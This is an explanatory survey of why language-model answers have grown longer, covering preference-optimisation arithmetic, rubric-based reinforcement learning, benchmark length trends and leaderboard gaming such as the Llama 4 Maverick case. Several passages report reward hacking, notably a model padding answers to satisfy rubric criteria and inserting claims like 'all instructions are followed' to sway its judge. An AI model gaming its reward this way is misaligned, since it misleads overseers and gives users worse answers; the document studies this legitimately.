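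DPO may lengthen answers for reasons besides biased labels. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues argue that the algorithm itself depends on length. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so if training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.1, the reward rises by 10β for a 100-token answer and 40β for a 400-token answer.

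SimPO, another method from 2024, avoids this by averaging over tokens. Its reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

(β / length of *y*) × log( probability of *y* given *x* ).

The same change in every token now raises the reward by 0.1β, whatever the answer's length. SimPO also requires the preferred answer's reward to exceed the rejected one's by a set margin.

Averaging corrects the arithmetic but leaves the labels unchanged, so a model trained with SimPO can still learn a wordier style if the preferred answers are wordier. Unlike Park's method, SimPO doesn't compare the new model with the starting one, so its objective has no penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Too much drift could weaken abilities that the preference data doesn't cover.

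### Rubric rewards in 2025 and 2026

Many recent experiments replace the reward model with a judge that checks each answer against a rubric written for that prompt. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. This should make the reward more specific than a single impression of quality, but answers can still get longer.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. They used either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, then checked the results with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. As training went on, answers became much longer and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones.

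A weak training judge caused part of the problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, all three checking models rejected 39% of the criteria it had newly begun to mark as met at the start of training, and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21%.

The rubric itself rewarded adding material, so the better judge didn't solve the problem. About 90% of the rubric weight was on criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and 8.6% was on criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "presence" criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell slightly.

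Suppose a rubric lists ten facts, each worth a tenth of the reward. An answer that states all ten in 150 words gets full marks, and so does a 900-word answer that states all ten along with three false claims, if no criterion covers those claims. A model that is unsure which facts are on the list earns the most reward by mentioning everything that might be on it.

On medical questions, the checking models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows how the ratings given without the rubric, on a 1 to 7 scale, changed after training with GPT-OSS-120B.

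| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

An outside benchmark can fail to show this decline if it rewards the same things as the training did. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. About 76% of HealthBench's rubric weight also goes to criteria that a response meets by including something.

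The study doesn't prove that these criteria caused the growth in length. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the two rose together, but they didn't retrain the model with a different balance of criteria. They ran each configuration only once, and the ratings without a rubric came from models, not people. But those models preferred the shorter answers, so a simple bias towards length can't explain their ratings.

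*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that rubric training sharply lowered its measure of how appropriate answers were, and tested whether length was the cause. A variant with answers 42% shorter did no better, and the paper calls length "the vehicle, not the cause". A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model restored appropriateness only by preventing the model from learning.

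Its remedy, ProRubric, combines related criteria into structured protocols instead of adding up separate points. When both methods were limited to 2,048 tokens, ProRubric beat ordinary rubric training in 83% of decided comparisons in medicine and 79% in science. A length penalty alone may therefore make answers shorter but no better, because covering many separate points still earns a higher reward.

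A model can also add text to persuade the judge. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), the model inserted claims such as "all instructions are followed" into its answers. *AdvancedIF* reports that adding criteria telling the judge to look for such text solved the problem. This fix works for tricks that developers have noticed, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) changes the reward during training so that the model can't rely on one simple template to satisfy a fixed rubric.

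Rubric rewards can therefore still make models much wordier in 2026. The clearest evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, and doesn't show how much wordier the same training would make current leading models.

### Longer reasoning with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning can also lengthen a model's output when no judge is involved. For maths and coding, a program can often check the final answer or run tests, and the reward depends only on whether the result is correct. *Elongation*, an entry in a practitioner's online glossary, explains that a longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to reach the right answer, so length grows even though the reward doesn't directly depend on it.

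The formula for the shift in length applies here too, but the extra reward per token comes from solving more problems. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems when it reasons for 500 tokens and 70% when it reasons for 1,000. Each extra token then adds 0.0002 to the expected reward on average, and training will lengthen the reasoning. This growth isn't evidence of length bias, because the extra tokens produce more correct answers.

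Longer reasoning can still be wasteful. If accuracy stays at 70% when the reasoning grows from 1,000 tokens to 3,000, the user waits longer and pays more for the same accuracy. Developers can penalize extra tokens in this case too, but here they can directly measure whether the penalty lowers accuracy.

Researchers need to report the length of the reasoning and the final answer separately, because a single average over all output tokens can't distinguish growth in one from growth in the other. A model may reason for thousands of tokens and then give a two-sentence reply. If the reply also gets longer, and a judge's preference was part of the reward, length bias is a possible cause.

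## Response length across released models and its link to leaderboards

Experiments show that biased judgements can make a model wordier. It's harder to tell whether this happened to the models people use, because developers publish little about their training and answers can grow for other reasons. The evidence is also mixed on whether answers have grown. Output on hard benchmark questions has become much longer, but newer models don't consistently write more when a short answer is enough.

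### Output on hard benchmark questions

In spring 2025, the research institute Epoch AI published an analysis titled "LLM responses to benchmark questions are getting longer over time". *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites it as finding that response length grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year for ordinary models and 5 a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *OckBench* (2025) cites the same rate for reasoning models.

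Epoch AI measured the average number of tokens a model produced per question on three tests. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, while MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME have competition maths problems. The table shows the figures for some of OpenAI's models on two of the tests, with reasoning models in the last two rows.

| Model | GPQA tokens | GPQA correct | MATH tokens | MATH correct |
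|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 216 | 31% | 349 | 23% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 532 | 42% | 765 | 40% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 588 | 49% | 671 | 51% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 726 | 48% | 791 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 797 | 67% | 1,300 | 83% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 2,990 | 50% | 3,640 | 82% |
| o3, high effort (April 2025) | 7,607 | 82% | 3,219 | 98% |

From GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, output length grew about 3.7-fold on both tests, roughly doubling each year. That yearly rate is close to Epoch's average for ordinary models.

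The rate for reasoning models is much less certain, because those in Epoch's data were all released between September 2024 and April 2025. Fivefold annual growth amounts to only about 2.6-fold growth over those seven months. The rate also depends on the test. From o1-preview to o3, output length rose 2.5-fold on GPQA but fell by 12% on MATH, even though Epoch ran o3 at high effort.

### Hidden reasoning and visible text

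Most of the tokens a reasoning model produces are reasoning that comes before its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 591 tokens per GPQA question in its ordinary mode and 13,013, 22 times as many, with extended thinking and a large token budget. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* puts the usual increase from extended thinking at 10 to 20 times, depending on how much the model reasons. A user may never see the reasoning, and a judge that receives only the final answer can't reward the reasoning's length.

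Outsiders can't always separate the two kinds of text. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that the reasoning text returned by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models doesn't get longer when the models reason for longer, which suggests that users receive only a summary. Some providers also report how many tokens their models used for reasoning, but Nous Research found these counts unreliable in many cases.

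The figures for ordinary models are more relevant to length bias because their output is the text a user or judge reads. Much of the growth in length may still be useful. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote far more on MATH than GPT-4o and solved many more problems.

The two versions of GPT-4o are more suspicious. From the May 2024 version to the November 2024 version, output length rose by 23% on GPQA and 18% on MATH, while accuracy fell by a point on each. On the harder OTIS problems, output length rose by 35% and accuracy stayed at 6%. Training on length-biased preferences could produce this pattern, but so could any other change in the model's style.

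### Excess length when a short answer is enough

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) tested models on prompts that need almost no text in reply. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 English prompts of three types, and each prompt has a minimal sufficient answer.

| Type of prompt | Number | Example | Minimal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear or empty input | 60 | ":):):)" | "Could you clarify your question?" |
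| Single fact | 126 | "Who wrote 1984?" | "George Orwell" |
| One-line code or command | 118 | "Count lines in file.txt using wc" | "wc -l file.txt" |

If the model's answer has *L* characters and the minimal answer has *B*, the excess length is

max(0, *L* − *B*).

The researchers take the median excess for each type of prompt and average the three medians. They exclude markdown symbols, and also hidden reasoning when the provider reports it separately. They don't check whether answers are correct, because they expect almost any current model to get these prompts right.

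The average excess length ranged from 23 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1,427 for GLM-4.5 across 76 entries, some of which are the same model with reasoning on and off. GLM-4.5's 95% interval starts at about 940 characters. Gemini 3 Flash answered the prompt "42" with an essay covering Douglas Adams, the atomic number of molybdenum, Jackie Robinson's shirt and a Spider-Man film.

Borisov and colleagues stress that excess length doesn't rise steadily with a model's release date or capability, since a 2023 model has the best score and some of the strongest models also rank near the top. These include GPT-5.2 (9th) and Claude Opus 4.5 (11th), while Gemini 2.5 Pro came 68th. The paper's trend line still slopes slightly upward. For the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and excess length is 0.21, so date accounts for about 4% of the variation. If the models were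 independent, the 95% interval would be about −0.05 to 0.45, which is compatible with no trend or a moderate one.

A single trend line also hides what individual developers did. Here are the results for successive OpenAI models, in characters.

| Model | Average excess | Unclear input | Single fact | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 51 | 44 | 28 | 82 |
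| GPT-4 Turbo | 253 | 79 | 63 | 616 |
| GPT-4o | 167 | 58 | 49 | 396 |
| GPT-4.1 | 168 | 93 | 84 | 328 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 273 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |

OpenAI's models became much wordier up to GPT-4 Turbo and then more concise, mainly because the later ones stopped surrounding a one-line command with explanation. On unclear input, however, the later models became wordier. Responses from the Chinese developer Z.AI's models shortened more sharply, from 1,427 characters for GLM-4.5 to 931 for GLM-4.6 and 66 for GLM-4.7. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote less than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 3 Flash wrote more than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

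YapBench's results and Epoch's data are compatible. GPT-4.1 wrote more than GPT-4 Turbo on competition maths but put less text around a one-line command. A model can learn to show more working where it helps while giving shorter answers elsewhere.

YapBench is a limited measure of everyday wordiness. The researchers sent every prompt without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, so the models may behave differently in a chatbot. The minimal answers also come from the researchers' own review, and users may want more than the minimum, such as a sentence explaining the git command they asked for.

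*Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), an earlier comparison, suggests that responses began getting longer before the period in which YapBench shows OpenAI's models giving shorter ones. It compared the length of models' answers with that of the reference answers in several datasets. Models from the GPT-3 family mostly wrote one to three times the reference length. GPT-4, Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral models mostly wrote three to ten times the reference length, and Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 often wrote more than ten times. In some of the datasets, the reference answers average fewer than ten tokens, so even an answer of a few sentences can have a high ratio.

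### Records of actual use

Two large records of real requests show opposite trends in output length. *State of AI* (2026) studied traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and found that the average number of output tokens had almost tripled, mostly because of reasoning. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to one platform between April 2025 and April 2026 and found that inputs got longer and outputs shorter.

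Neither trend shows how the length of an answer to a given prompt has changed. Coding agents send a model large amounts of code and often need only a brief reply, so output per request falls as they become more common. In the data from Nixon and colleagues, the average request had about 5,850 input tokens and 410 output tokens. Their records also cover 9,174 models, and the number in use each day changed considerably over the year. To measure how models' response lengths have changed, researchers have to keep the prompts fixed, as Epoch and YapBench do.

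### AlpacaEval's table of March 2024

If developers made their models' answers longer to climb the AlpacaEval leaderboard, those models should lose places when the benchmark controls for length. The March 2024 table shows this pattern. Several open models tuned on preference data averaged 2,200 to 2,600 characters per answer and lost eight places under length control. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters and gained twenty places.

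The pattern fits optimisation against the benchmark. A small team could run AlpacaEval cheaply on every version of its model and publish the one with the highest win rate. This would tend to select a wordy version, even if nobody intended to make the answers longer. OpenAI had no reason to tune GPT-4's June version to this benchmark, because the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't yet exist.

Length control lowers the ranking of most models that give long answers, whatever the reason for the length. The open models may have learned to write more from preference data in which the chosen answers were longer, even if their developers ignored AlpacaEval. In experiments with direct preference optimisation, small differences in the training pairs produced large increases in length. The table doesn't show whether a team tuned its model for the leaderboard or used a standard dataset and reported the result.

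The comparison with GPT-4 also partly compares model generations. On Epoch's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote 2.2 to 2.5 times as many tokens as the June version of GPT-4. The open models in the table wrote responses about twice as long as that version's, so their length was in line with what OpenAI was then releasing. Some teams also trained their models on answers or verdicts from newer OpenAI models, and their models could have picked up the longer style that way.

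Each team's unreleased model versions would provide stronger evidence. If the version with the highest raw win rate was usually the longest-winded, and the team chose it over shorter-winded ones that people liked as much, the benchmark affected the choice.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 cited an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, which put it in second place. Meta described the experimental version as optimised for conversation and said it also did well on Arena. Meta released a different version for download.

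Within days, Arena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what Arena expected from developers, and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, with the prompts, answers and votes, and changed its rules. In an early analysis, it found that style and tone had been important to the result. The released version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it.

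This is the clearest public case of a developer adapting a model to voters' preferences and using the score to promote a different model. It is weaker evidence about length, because the experimental version also differed in tone, emoji and formatting, and its training may have improved its answers. The released version isn't especially terse. It averaged 343 excess characters on YapBench and came 55th of 76, so brevity alone can't fully explain why it placed 32nd when the experimental version placed 2nd.

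Anyone with the released model could now run it on the prompts Arena published and compare its answers with the experimental version's. That would show how much longer the experimental answers were and whether the extra text contained anything useful.

### Private testing and overfitting

*The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that Maverick was part of a wider problem. Arena let some developers privately test several unreleased versions and publish only the best result. The paper identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

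Picking the highest-scoring of many versions inflates the score even if all are equally good. Suppose 27 equally good versions each have a score with a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release should gradually remove this error.

Choosing among versions that differ in style has a more lasting effect. Arena's voters tend to favour longer answers, so if 27 versions differ in length and little else, one of the longer ones will usually score highest, and its lead will hold as more votes come in. A developer can make its model wordier this way without aiming for length.

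*The Leaderboard Illusion* also tested whether training on Arena's data raises scores on similar prompts. Increasing the share of Arena data in the training mixture from 0% to 70% raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, didn't improve. The paper called this overfitting because the gain was specific to Arena's kind of prompt.

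Arena disputed the paper, replying that private testing helps developers find out which version people prefer, that any developer can submit models, and that it publishes scores only for released models. It also objected that the win rates came from a model judge on 500 fixed prompts, so the experiment was weak evidence about a leaderboard built on fresh human votes.

The last objection is fair, because the Arena-Hard result was decided by model judges, which favour long and formatted answers, and the gain might have been smaller with human voters. Arena's point about released models is harder to accept for April 2025, when its leaderboard ranked a version of Maverick that Meta had not released, though Arena said this was not what it had expected. The claim that private testing finds the version people prefer doesn't answer the concern about style, because length is one of the things voters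 prefer.

### Other reasons for longer answers

User preference is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because Arena votes are a sample of it. A company that ignored leaderboards but trained its models on its own users' choices would probably also get longer responses. Preference explains added information better than it explains padding, which people usually rejected in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

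Harder prompts can explain part of the growth in the usage records. *State of AI* found that programming prompts averaged three to four times the length of general ones and accounted for most of the growth in input. Prompts can't explain the growth in Epoch's data, because every model answered the same questions.

Reasoning training probably explains much of the growth in response length, even for models that don't reason in a separate step. Between December 2024 and March 2025, DeepSeek-V3's output on MATH rose from 1,047 to 1,499 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 65% to 76%. A preference for wordy answers wouldn't by itself explain the higher accuracy.

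Reasoning lengthens the final answer in some models but not in others. Borisov and colleagues ran some models with reasoning on and off and counted only the visible text.

| Model | Excess with reasoning off | Excess with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 426 | 215 |
| Qwen-Plus | 267 | 800 |

Reasoning made almost no difference to the first two models, halved the excess for the third and tripled it for the fourth. So the long hidden reasoning of recent models doesn't necessarily lead to long answers.

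Pricing by token gives a company another reason to tolerate wordiness. At $10 per million tokens, a customer pays an extra dollar per thousand answers if each answer contains 100 needless tokens. *The Price of Progress* (2025) suggests that larger models and more reasoning have offset, and in some cases outweighed, the falling price of a given level of performance.

The incentive reverses when customers pay a flat monthly subscription, because the company then pays for every extra token. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* notes that closed models, whose developers pay to run them, tend to use fewer tokens than open ones, and suggests that cost encourages brevity. YapBench only partly supports this. Many of OpenAI's models are concise, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite are closed and wordy, while the open Kimi K2 ranked second for brevity. Most large developers sell both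 subscriptions and per-token access, so their pricing gives them incentives for both shorter and longer responses.

### Pressure towards shorter answers

Model developers have also begun to let users control response length. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a verbosity setting for software developers, with low, medium and high levels. The setting is separate from reasoning effort, so a developer can ask for extensive reasoning and a brief reply. According to OpenAI figures cited in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, raising reasoning effort from medium to high produces 1.6 times as many output tokens.

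Companies have also said they want their models to be brief by default. Anthropic tells developers that its Claude 4.5 models are more concise than earlier ones. On YapBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced less excess text than Claude 3.5 Haiku (333 characters against 401), but Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (285 against 200). The benchmark doesn't include the models released between these versions, and Anthropic's description may apply to other tasks, such as progress reports during a long coding session.

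Some developers train directly for brevity. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, the company DatologyAI trained small models to answer questions about images, using data selected for short, correct answers. Its 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69.1% accuracy on 20 tests with about 30 tokens per answer, while Qwen3.5-4B averaged 70.4% with 1,284. The shorter model used about one thirty-fifth of the computing power per correct answer. DatologyAI sells this kind of data selection, and the tests reward correct answers, not helpful explanations. Still, the result shows that a model can omit nearly all of its visible text on such questions with little loss of accuracy.

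Leaderboards may still have influenced the length of earlier models' answers, even though GPT-5 and GLM-4.7 give shorter ones. By mid-2025 Arena was apparently ranking models with style control by default, so developers had less to gain from long answers. Rising computing costs and complaints from users would also have encouraged shorter answers.

### How to separate the causes

AlpacaEval's switch to length control in March 2024 offers a natural experiment, because it reduced the reward for long answers on that leaderboard without changing users' tastes or token prices. Researchers could compare response lengths before and after the switch between models whose developers submitted to AlpacaEval and similar models whose developers didn't.

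Suppose that, on a fixed set of prompts, answers from models submitted to a public leaderboard fell from 2,400 to 2,000 characters, while answers from other models fell from 1,800 to 1,700. The submitted models' answers would have shortened by 300 characters more, which would suggest that the leaderboard had been keeping them long. The comparison would need enough models, and the two groups would have to be on similar trends beforehand. Teams that submit models may also differ from other teams in their data and methods.

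Records of private testing would be more direct evidence. An auditor would need each tested version's average answer length, its score with and without style control, and whether the developer released it. If developers regularly chose longer versions that had no advantage under style control, voters' preference for length was deciding which models reached the public. Arena has the scores and answers, but only the developers know why they chose a version.

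A chatbot company could test user taste without a leaderboard by randomly giving some users shorter answers by default for several weeks. It could then record whether they asked more follow-up questions, completed their tasks or switched back to longer answers. Votes on a single pair of answers can't show how users respond over time, because a reader who likes one detailed answer may tire of reading one every time.

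Researchers could study the role of pricing by comparing the same model's default response length in a flat-rate app and in a service that charges by the token. They would have to use the same prompts and know each product's system prompt, since a company can shorten its app's answers by adding one sentence there without changing the model.
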